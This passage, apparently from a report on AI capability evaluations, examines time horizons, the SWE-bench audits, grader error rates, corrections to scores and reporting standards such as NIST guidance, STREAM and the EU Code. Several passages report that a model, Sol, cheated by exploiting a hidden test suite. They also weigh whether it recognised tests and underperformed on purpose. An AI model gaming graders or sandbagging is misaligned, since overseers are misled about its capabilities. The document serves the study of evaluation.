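Even a reliable score of 270 hours would not have shown that Sol could automate AI research. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas months of research involve other people and unclear goals. One of the method's main authors explained in a post for METR (2026) that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work a model can take over, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix. METR did not name a horizon at which Sol would have reached the Critical threshold, so an outsider can't tell what score would have changed the verdict.

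All three scores would be too low if Sol had recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. The evidence on this is ambiguous. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, which could mean either that it recognised tests less often or that it recognised them without saying so.

Later data from real work support METR's conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, four months after METR's report, agents working without help still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. These are OpenAI's own estimates, but they cover the work that the threshold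 is about.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation of METR's measurements gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the difference arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled newcomer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of three to four times. Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools.

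### Newer tests and evidence from inside a company

METR has since looked at AI research more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on information from inside the company. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This estimate is closer to what a self-improvement threshold describes than any time horizon is. It is also much harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

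In November 2026, METR also published new test results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them as evidence on how far models could accelerate AI research. Newsroom America reports that the update adds tasks far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

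Longer tasks should reduce the extrapolation that made Sol's scores unstable. Having people score open-ended work also removes the hidden test suite that Sol exploited. But a verdict then depends on whether METR's staff agree on what makes an evaluation useful, and another group of researchers might set a different standard.

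## The SWE-bench audits and the problem of faulty graders

METR's three scores for Sol differ because Sol cheated, but a grader can also misjudge an honest attempt by rejecting a correct solution or accepting an incorrect one. Evidence of both errors comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024 and audited in 2026.

OpenAI treated programming skill as evidence of whether a model could act on its own. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists the benchmark among several tests it used to track the "Medium" level of model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, o3-mini was the first model to reach that level, because of its better coding and research engineering. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, SWE-bench Verified was one of five tests for AI self-improvement. Both models did well on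 it, but OpenAI placed them below the "High" threshold because they did badly on more open-ended work. By the time of GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI no longer included SWE-bench Verified among its self-improvement tests.

### How the tests judge a patch

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the developers fixed it, and writes a patch. A program then runs tests from the project that the model cannot see. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The others pass on the old code and check that the patch has not broken anything else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

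The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not to recognise every correct one. In one problem from the original SWE-bench, the issue is about a function that ignores a setting called "copy". The test requires a warning in the exact words the developers agreed on in a discussion the model never sees.

OpenAI created the Verified set to remove such problems. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 problems, assigned three to each, and discarded a problem if any of its reviewers found a serious flaw. This removed 68% of them. GPT-4o's score with the best scaffold rose from 16% on the original set to 33% on the new one. The new set contains a larger share of easy problems, which explains part of the rise, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if many of the discarded problems were unsolvable.

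### What the audits found

By early 2026, progress on the Verified set had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the flaws they found. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

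In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests require specific implementation details. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for things that aren't in the issue. For example, one issue describes a single bug in a function that solves equations, but the developers fixed three bugs at once and the tests cover all three. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

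OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set. If its judgments are right, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed, and the 362 it did not audit may include more. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the whole set was invalid. Some of the difference may come from how strictly reviewers judge the problems, since Epoch noted that a looser standard would put its estimate near 5%.

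OpenAI's way of choosing problems also made it much easier to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept bad ones. If a strong model keeps failing a problem, its tests may well be rejecting correct solutions. Tests weak enough to accept bad solutions are more likely to belong to the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently.

Flaws on this scale can reverse a verdict. Suppose a model solves 350 of the 500 problems, or 70%, and all 82 flawed problems are among its failures. Leaving them out raises its score to 350 of 418, or 84%. Developers have also left out problems that would not run properly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that GPT-5's score was based on 477 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489. These omissions matter less. A version of o3 scored 71% on 477 problems, and would have scored 68% on the full set if it had failed the other 23.

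Unfair tests are harder to correct for when models remember the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, and all three reproduced specific details of some fixes or problem descriptions. An unfair test can therefore reject a correct patch from one model and accept a patch from an equally skilled model that has seen the answer.

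OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter checked the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken. The two counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the public set, and OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both counts could be too low.

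*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the issue was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks whose tests are too weak. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 25% and 23%, close to the top of the other audit's range.

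Models can pass broken tasks, so these tasks do not simply cap the score. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means that it solved about 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 tasks are sound. By that count, the model passed at least 56 broken tasks, and by the engineers' count at least 105. Weak tests, lucky guesses and memory could each explain some of these passes. Removing all broken tasks would lower the score of a model that had passed an unusually large share of them.

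### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines the opposite error. METR hired four maintainers from three of the 12 projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 47 patches written by people and 296 written by five AI models. Most of the AI patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches were AI-written.

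The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The models' adjusted scores from the maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR also calculated time horizons from this data. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes using the test results and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions.

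Some of the rejected patches were correct. The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to fix the issue. A company that wants to know whether a model could replace an engineer should count all three. Someone worried about cyberattacks can ignore code quality, since an intruder's program need not follow a project's style guide. The share of solutions that a grader wrongly accepts therefore depends on which capability the threshold covers.

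METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers' verdicts are probably too harsh for a test of what a model can do at its best.

METR also looked for correct patches that the tests had rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and METR had not. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

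### Rubrics and model graders

A program can test a code patch by running it, but evaluators need a rubric to grade open-ended answers, such as a written plan for growing a virus. The rubric breaks a good answer into points that a grader can check. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to write questions and detailed rubrics covering five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to the release. A language model, o1-preview, graded the answers. OpenAI compared its grades with those of a trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and the grader based on the expert's feedback.

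This is a sensible way to build a grader, but it does little to validate it. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't give the rate at which the grader agreed with the expert. Even a high rate would be weak evidence if it were measured on the same answers OpenAI used to make the adjustments. Scaffolds need separate development and test tasks for the same reason. Using a single expert also can't show how much experts differ.

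*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough validation, using 24 investment banking tasks. The method would carry over to biology, though the error rates may not. Experts had written a rubric for each task, typically with about 100 pass-or-fail criteria. Two bankers independently judged all 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected other mistakes.

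The two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the points. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people who both mark about two-thirds of points as met will often agree even if they guess. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With chance agreement of about 55%, kappa is 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Evaluators should report kappa for biology rubrics too.

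Dücker and colleagues also found that instructions can make a grader stricter without making it more accurate. They gave their own grader, Gandalf, a page of guidance on banking conventions and on how to inspect the work. Its rejection rate then rose by about 2 percentage points. It caught more real failures but also rejected more good work, and its overall accuracy showed no clear change. A developer could move a score that is close to a threshold by rewriting the grader's instructions, and could truthfully report that the new grader was as accurate as the old one.

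A grader that marks individual points well can still give a misleading total. If every step earns the same credit, a plan with one fatal mistake may score well, as the plans in Anthropic's weapons-planning trial did. The rubric's writer has to decide which points are essential and whether missing one fails the whole answer.

### How grader errors change a score

The effect of grader errors on a score depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. The false-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. The score that evaluators observe is then

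observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-acceptance rate.

Suppose a model answers 45% of questions correctly, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 15% of incorrect ones. The observed rate is 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.51. If the threshold is 50%, the model reaches it only because of the grader's errors. More questions or repeated runs would not help, because the observed rate would converge on 51%.

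Dücker and colleagues published error counts from which these rates can be calculated for real graders. The last column of the table applies the rates to a hypothetical set of answers with a true rate of 45%.

| Grader | Sensitivity | False acceptance | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Judge, using Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 36% | 60.2% |
| Gandalf, using Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 14% | 49.5% |
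| Gandalf, using GPT-5.4 | 90% | 4% | 43.2% |
| Gandalf, using GPT-6.1-Sol | 84% | 3% | 39.1% |

The same answers could score anywhere from 39% to 60%, depending on the grader. Three of the graders are the same program running different language models. The versions with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol are not clearly different on the paper's main measure of accuracy, but one would give a score ten points higher than the other. Dücker and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kinds of error when choosing a grader.

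A biased grader can also look unbiased if its errors cancel out. On the bankers' data, where the true rate was 66.3%, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash gave 66.4% because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out. At a true rate of 45%, there are more incorrect answers to accept and fewer correct ones to reject, so the score is 4.5 points too high. The errors cancel only when the true rate equals f / (f + 1 − s), where s is the sensitivity and f the false-acceptance rate. For the grader in the earlier example, this is 75%. Below that rate, the grader makes a model look more capable than it is, and above it, less capable. Comparing the grader's average score with people's on one strong model is therefore not enough to validate the grader.

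### Correcting the score

If s and f are known and s is larger than f, evaluators can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

In the example this gives (0.51 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.45, and the model is below the threshold again. The parties could instead keep the raw score and set the threshold at 55% before the test, because a true rate of 50% would produce an observed rate of 55% with this grader.

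METR's adjustment for inconsistent maintainers is a simple version of this correction. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. This assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch (f = 0). If they accepted 5% of bad patches, that model's corrected score would be 46%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score between 43% and 63%.

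Correcting a score makes it less precise, because dividing by s − f enlarges the sampling error and the estimates of s and f add errors of their own. If evaluators estimated the two rates in the example from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the corrected score on a 500-question test would have a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the raw score. About half of the corrected score's variance would come from uncertainty about the grader, which adding questions to the test would not reduce.

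### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the new model's answers as it had in the validation. Suppose the new model writes fluent, confident mistakes, and the grader accepts 25% of them instead of 15%. With a true rate of 45%, the observed rate is 56.5%, and the correction lowers it only to 52%, still above the threshold. The opposite can happen if a model gives terse answers and the grader accepts only 85% of its correct ones. With a true rate of 55%, the corrected score is 48%, and the evaluators miss a dangerous capability.

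Error rates do seem to vary between models. The maintainers in METR's study complained about code quality much more often with GPT-5 than with the Anthropic models. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but more also passed without properly fixing the issue. METR had too few failed patches to estimate a separate rate of wrong rejections for each model, so it used one rate for all five. A model that has memorized the answers is more likely to pass an unfair test, and one that looks for loopholes, as Sol did, raises the false-acceptance rate on its own runs.

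Error rates also depend on what is being graded. Gandalf misjudged about 5% of points that required checking a stated figure and 16% of those about visual presentation. On a second set of tasks, involving calendars and messages, its false-acceptance rate was 6%, compared with 14% on the first. In the joint exercise, model judges were too lenient on some kinds of task and too strict on others. A correction based on questions about laboratory protocols may therefore be wrong for questions about acquiring materials.

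It is safer to check the grader on the answers of the model under test. Suppose the grader accepts 204 of 400 answers, or 51%. Experts who do not know its decisions reread a random 50 of the accepted answers and a random 50 of the rejected ones. They find that 42 of the accepted answers and 2 of the rejected ones are correct. The estimated true rate is

0.51 × 42/50 + 0.49 × 2/50 ≈ 0.45.

This method needs no error rates from other models, only experts whose judgment both parties trust. The 95% margin in this example is about 7 points either way, so with a result this close to 50%, the experts would need to read more answers. They must also read both the answers the grader accepted and those it rejected. Under the hospital specification, two people read the log of every success, which catches wrong acceptances but would miss any working attack that the grader rejected.

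## Standards for running and reporting a test

An outsider can catch a faulty grader only by rereading the answers it graded, so evaluators have to keep and share those answers. Several bodies have now written down what evaluators should do, keep and share. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an international network of government institutes have written guidance on running automated tests. A group of researchers wrote STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, and the European Union has a Code of Practice backed by law. These documents differ in how much of a test an outsider could repeat if evaluators followed them, and in their grounds for rejecting a verdict.

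### NIST's draft guidance

NIST released the first draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency called the practices preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance was still a draft in July, when the international network cited it.

The reporting practices matter most to an outsider. Evaluators should consider publishing the result for each task as well as the average, and NIST lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 30 of 50 tasks, and an outsider reruns the test and also gets 30. If the model solved the same 30 tasks both times, it has probably mastered those and not the rest. If only about 18 tasks were solved in both runs, the overlap is no larger than chance would produce, and the model seems to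 have roughly a 60% chance at every task. The totals alone can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters a great deal under a criterion that counts any success.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that NIST require repeated runs and runs with reworded prompts. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. In the Princeton researchers' own study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. A developer that publishes five runs instead of one also gives outsiders a range in which a fair repetition should fall.

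Even a careful repetition can give a different score if the outsider uses new tasks. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Running the same 50 tasks hundreds of times would measure accuracy on those 50 almost exactly, but the estimate for similar tasks could still have a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points. A capability threshold concerns similar tasks in general, since no attacker will face exactly those 50. If the developer gets 52% and an outsider with 50 new tasks gets 45%, the lower score does not refute the developer's result, because the standard error of the difference is about 10 points.

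### The same grading but different prompts

In July 2026, the institutes that ran the joint exercises published *Best Practice*, a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft, with more detail on elicitation, and is written for third-party evaluators.

Evaluators should always grade every model with the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. Whether they should also generate the answers with the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. To find out what each model can do at its best, they may need different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide the ability of another.

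Here is an invented example, in which two models answer the same biology questions, one grader applies one rubric, and the threshold is 50%.

| | Same prompt for both | Best prompt found for each |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 44% | 58% |
| Model B | 52% | 54% |

With the same prompt, only Model B reaches the threshold. With the best prompts, both models reach it and Model A does better. A correct answer means the same thing in all four scores, so evaluators can compare them with the same threshold. A dangerous-capability test should use the best-prompt scores in the right-hand column, because an attacker will use whatever prompt works.

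The right-hand column does not compare the models under equal conditions. If engineers tried 60 prompts on Model A and five on Model B, the four-point gap may reflect their effort rather than a difference between the models. The network asks evaluators to record each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the score, but does not ask them to spend equal effort on each model. A developer trying to show that its new model is no more dangerous than the last should still spend equal effort on both, since it could otherwise get that result by searching less for prompts that work on the new model.

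Using the same grader does not guarantee equal treatment either, because a model judge can be biased towards some models' answers. The network therefore recommends checking the grader for bias and comparing its marks with human marks on a representative sample.

### What the network asks evaluators to keep

Tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, according to the network. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set and scoring on the remaining 20–30%.

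This division makes the score on a small test less precise. With 50 tasks, the final score would come from only 10 to 15. For a model with a true rate of 45%, the standard error would rise from 7 points to between 13 and 16. Anthropic's bioweapons test has 33 questions, so only seven to ten would remain. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions usually matters more. For a small test, it is better to tune on separate tasks, as in the hospital specification.

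Evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's and the judge's work, along with the model version, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. They should also record which company hosted the model, because hosts may run the same model in compressed form or with a shorter memory. An outsider who gets a lower score from another host may therefore have tested what is effectively a weaker model. With these records, an outsider could repeat most of a test and find out why the second score differed. But the network asks evaluators only to retain the logs, not to publish them, so each evaluator decides whether outsiders can see them.

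The guidance also gives an outsider little basis for rejecting a verdict, because it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Its glossary calls pre-registration best practice, but its steps only require evaluators to decide beforehand what they want to measure. It also leaves out uplift trials and tests of safeguards. Many of its practices still apply to tests of agents, but it refers evaluators to other documents for scaffolds and test environments. It therefore fits a set of biology questions much better than AISI's cyber ranges or Active Site's laboratory trial.

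### STREAM, a standard for reports

Evaluators can run a test well but publish only a percentage. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a comparison with people or another baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Not all apply to every test, since some concern only human graders and others only model graders. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise.

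For example, under the criterion on rule-in and rule-out results, a report gets half a point if it states whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. For the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would indicate either conclusion, justify them briefly and state whether the developer chose them before the test. With this information, an outsider can see whether the developer changed the ranges after seeing the score.

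All the information has to be in the developer's report itself. If a benchmark's paper includes experts' scores but the developer's report leaves them out, the report gets no credit for them. This rule is strict, but it saves readers from gathering the evidence from many documents.

Some details would help a person build a weapon, so McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out a pathogen's name or a protocol's steps in a sample question, as long as readers can still tell how hard the question is. A developer can also withhold a detail entirely without losing credit if it confirms in the report that it gave the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. The public still can't check the evidence, so the value of the statement depends on how specific it is. For example, "We reviewed the elicitation methods" is much weaker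 than "we tried 30 other prompts and none raised the score by more than two points".

STREAM also asks which safeguards were active during the test, which can matter more than anything else about the setup. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio assessed a new model before its release, it compared the model with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which refused 35–90% of the questions in some biology tests. If a model could answer 70% of the questions correctly but refuses half of them at random, it scores 35%. A reader who doesn't know about the refusals would underestimate the model's knowledge. SecureBio therefore also calculates scores corrected for refusals. This correction requires an assumption about how well the model would have answered the questions it refused, which may well be the ones closest to real weapons work.

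### What three model reports leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of STREAM's developers, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 that predate it. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. Usually two of the researchers scored each test independently, and then all three settled the differences. The companies could object before publication.

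Of the 23 criteria in the overall count, eight were fully satisfied and another eight partly satisfied by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating concretely which results would have led to a different conclusion.

Individual tests met fewer criteria than this combined count suggests. The best-reported test in the Opus 4 card at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The Opus 4 test's 11 criteria are worth between 5.5 and 11 points, depending on how many it met in full, so its score could be from 24% to 48%.

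The o3 report shows how much one missing detail can matter. OpenAI found that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick the single correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement because both models were already near the highest score the test could usefully measure. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have disclosed that it used a different one, but developers that use the easier format now can.

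Reed and colleagues used other publications to add the human scores missing from the Gemini report. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison unfairly favors the model because the experts answered in the harder format. Even so, these figures would worry a reader more than seeing only that Gemini improved on its predecessor.

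### STREAM applied to one system card

The Opus 4 system card is a useful test case because Anthropic published more about its thresholds than the other two companies did.

| What STREAM asks for | What the card gives | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A person with a basic technical background who wants to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Argue about whether each test fits such a person |
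| Rule-in and rule-out results | A line for most tests, such as expert level or better on 27 of 33 bioweapons questions | Check the score against the line |
| An example question | None for the bioweapons questions | Only guess whether they require recall or planning |
| Elicitation | Some conditions, but not the full procedure | Suspect that a better prompt would raise the score, without being able to show it |
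| Human comparison | An expert average of 22.1% on the virology questions with images | See that the model did better than the experts |
| Uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval for those virology questions | Estimate one from the number of questions |
| Results that would change the conclusion | No rule for combining the tests | Reject individual lines, but not show that the evidence required another verdict |

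An outsider could not repeat the private tests and could reject only parts of the argument. Anthropic gives its external testing partners the full assessment, but under STREAM its report would get credit for withheld details only if it identified them and a partner provided a statement about them.

The first version of STREAM also doesn't cover Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, because it applies only to benchmarks and not to trials with people. McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice on reporting such trials.

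Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran the final round of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. This avoids a doubt that applied to the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose uplift figure came from an earlier version and might not have held for the released one. The institute also notes that Anthropic concentrated on biology and ran no tests of chemical risk on Sonnet 4.5, so readers could not judge its chemical-weapons risk even from a complete report on its biology benchmarks.

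### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can ignore NIST, the network and STREAM without penalty. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

As the network points out, Appendix 3 of this chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test itself and not caused by a flaw in the method. The wrong file name in the joint exercise is a failure of internal validity. A result is externally valid if it carries over to conditions outside the test, which is doubtful for a cyber range without defenders. A result is reproducible if others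 get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Appendix 3 also requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, to avoid underestimating a model because the evaluators used it badly or because it deliberately underperformed. At a minimum, companies must match both what the relevant attackers could get out of the model and the tools and scaffolds it will have in ordinary use. If a company allows one attempt per task while the attacker in its own scenario could make ten, an outsider can object that the test falls short of this requirement.

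The Code is much less specific about where the threshold should be. Each company sets its own risk tiers and decides which tier makes a model unacceptable. For risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, the company must define the tiers by capability, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also justify its choices and leave a safety margin. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. Two companies could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same score and both follow the Code, provided each could justify its tier.

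The European Commission receives more information than the public does. Companies that sign must send it their framework and a report on each model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, whereas STREAM calls for one example question.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, so a company that hasn't signed the Code faces the same penalties but has to show in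 some other way that it complies.

These powers make the Commission the only outsider here that can both check the evidence behind a report and act on what it finds. It could reject a verdict because the elicitation was too weak or the company's reasons for a tier are unsound. But the Code contains no number that a company's threshold must meet, so the Commission can't fault a threshold for missing one.

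### Standards that go out of date

One objection to any standard is that methods change quickly, so evaluators may follow rules written for older models. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article on the NIST draft, gives a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a fixed limit for agents. AISI allows 200 times as many on The Last Ones, and some models could have used more. The two budgets may count tokens differently, but an evaluator who used the smaller one would probably conclude that no model can take over the simulated network.

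NIST has tried to avoid this problem in other documents. Its 2025 outline for an international standard on testing AI leaves out specific methods because they change so fast. Its August 2026 draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage procedure for building their own assessments instead of a single test for everyone. McCaslin and colleagues likewise call STREAM a first version and expect to revise it.

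Flexible wording makes it harder for outsiders to show that a developer broke a standard. A developer required only to use "appropriate" elicitation can defend almost any budget, whereas outsiders can check a specific requirement, such as allowing ten attempts. The best compromise is to specify what developers must report and let them choose the method. For example, a rule that every report must state the token budget and the score at half that budget will still be useful when budgets are a hundred times larger. Readers could also compare that score with the final one to see whether the model was still improving when it ran out of tokens.

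### Test questions that leak into training data

Publishing a test lets anyone repeat it, but it also lets the questions and answers get into the data on which developers train their next models. Suppose a model would answer 45% of new questions correctly and has memorised the answers to 15% of the published ones. Its expected score is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 ≈ 0.53,

which puts it above a threshold of 50%. In a dangerous-capability test, such contamination produces false alarms. It can also lead to missed dangers, because a developer that knows of the leak can dismiss a high score as memory when the model really has the skill.

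According to DCOD, the NIST draft's precautions include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a test put in its files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the files. The test may have leaked even if the model can't reproduce the string, because someone could have copied the questions to a website without it or discussed the answers in other words.

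Keeping the test private works better, but then outsiders can't repeat it. A trusted body could partly solve this by holding the questions and running the test for everyone. In July 2026 NIST started such a programme, which tests models on data their developers have never seen. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that process images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tasks is a test for dangerous capabilities, and participation is voluntary, but the same arrangement could work for virology questions.

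A chemistry test from October 2026 comes closer to that purpose. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI and NIST's AI centre developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and the questions were kept private. About 30 frontier models got roughly half the questions right on average, and the best got about 67%. Scale AI's head of policy argues that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. That is a good reason for secrecy, though it comes from a company that makes such tests. Outsiders have to trust Scale AI and NIST that the questions are sound, and the faults in SWE-bench show that even carefully made tests can contain many broken questions.

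Test makers don't have to keep every question secret. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one example question gives readers a much better idea of what a score means, with far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. Test makers could also retire some questions each year and publish them with the answer key and the models' answers. Outsiders could then check the grading of the old questions while the new ones stayed secret. This would reveal a bad rubric a year late, after it had affected one release decision but before the next.

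### Complete reports with the wrong threshold

The last objection is that a developer can report everything and still set its threshold in the wrong place. McCaslin and colleagues accept this. They say a report can follow STREAM even if the test and the risk assessment are badly flawed, and they warn readers not to use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM also gives every criterion one point, so a report loses as much for omitting the number of questions in a test as for omitting what would have changed its conclusion.

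Complete reporting makes a bad threshold easier to challenge, as with Anthropic's impossible threshold of fivefold uplift. In a fictional sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer treats a score below 60% on a laboratory test as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skills, because science undergraduates score 60%. Under STREAM, the developer should report how it recruited those undergraduates and motivated them to do their best. If they were unpaid and rushed, a critic can argue that 60% is the wrong threshold and test other students under better conditions.

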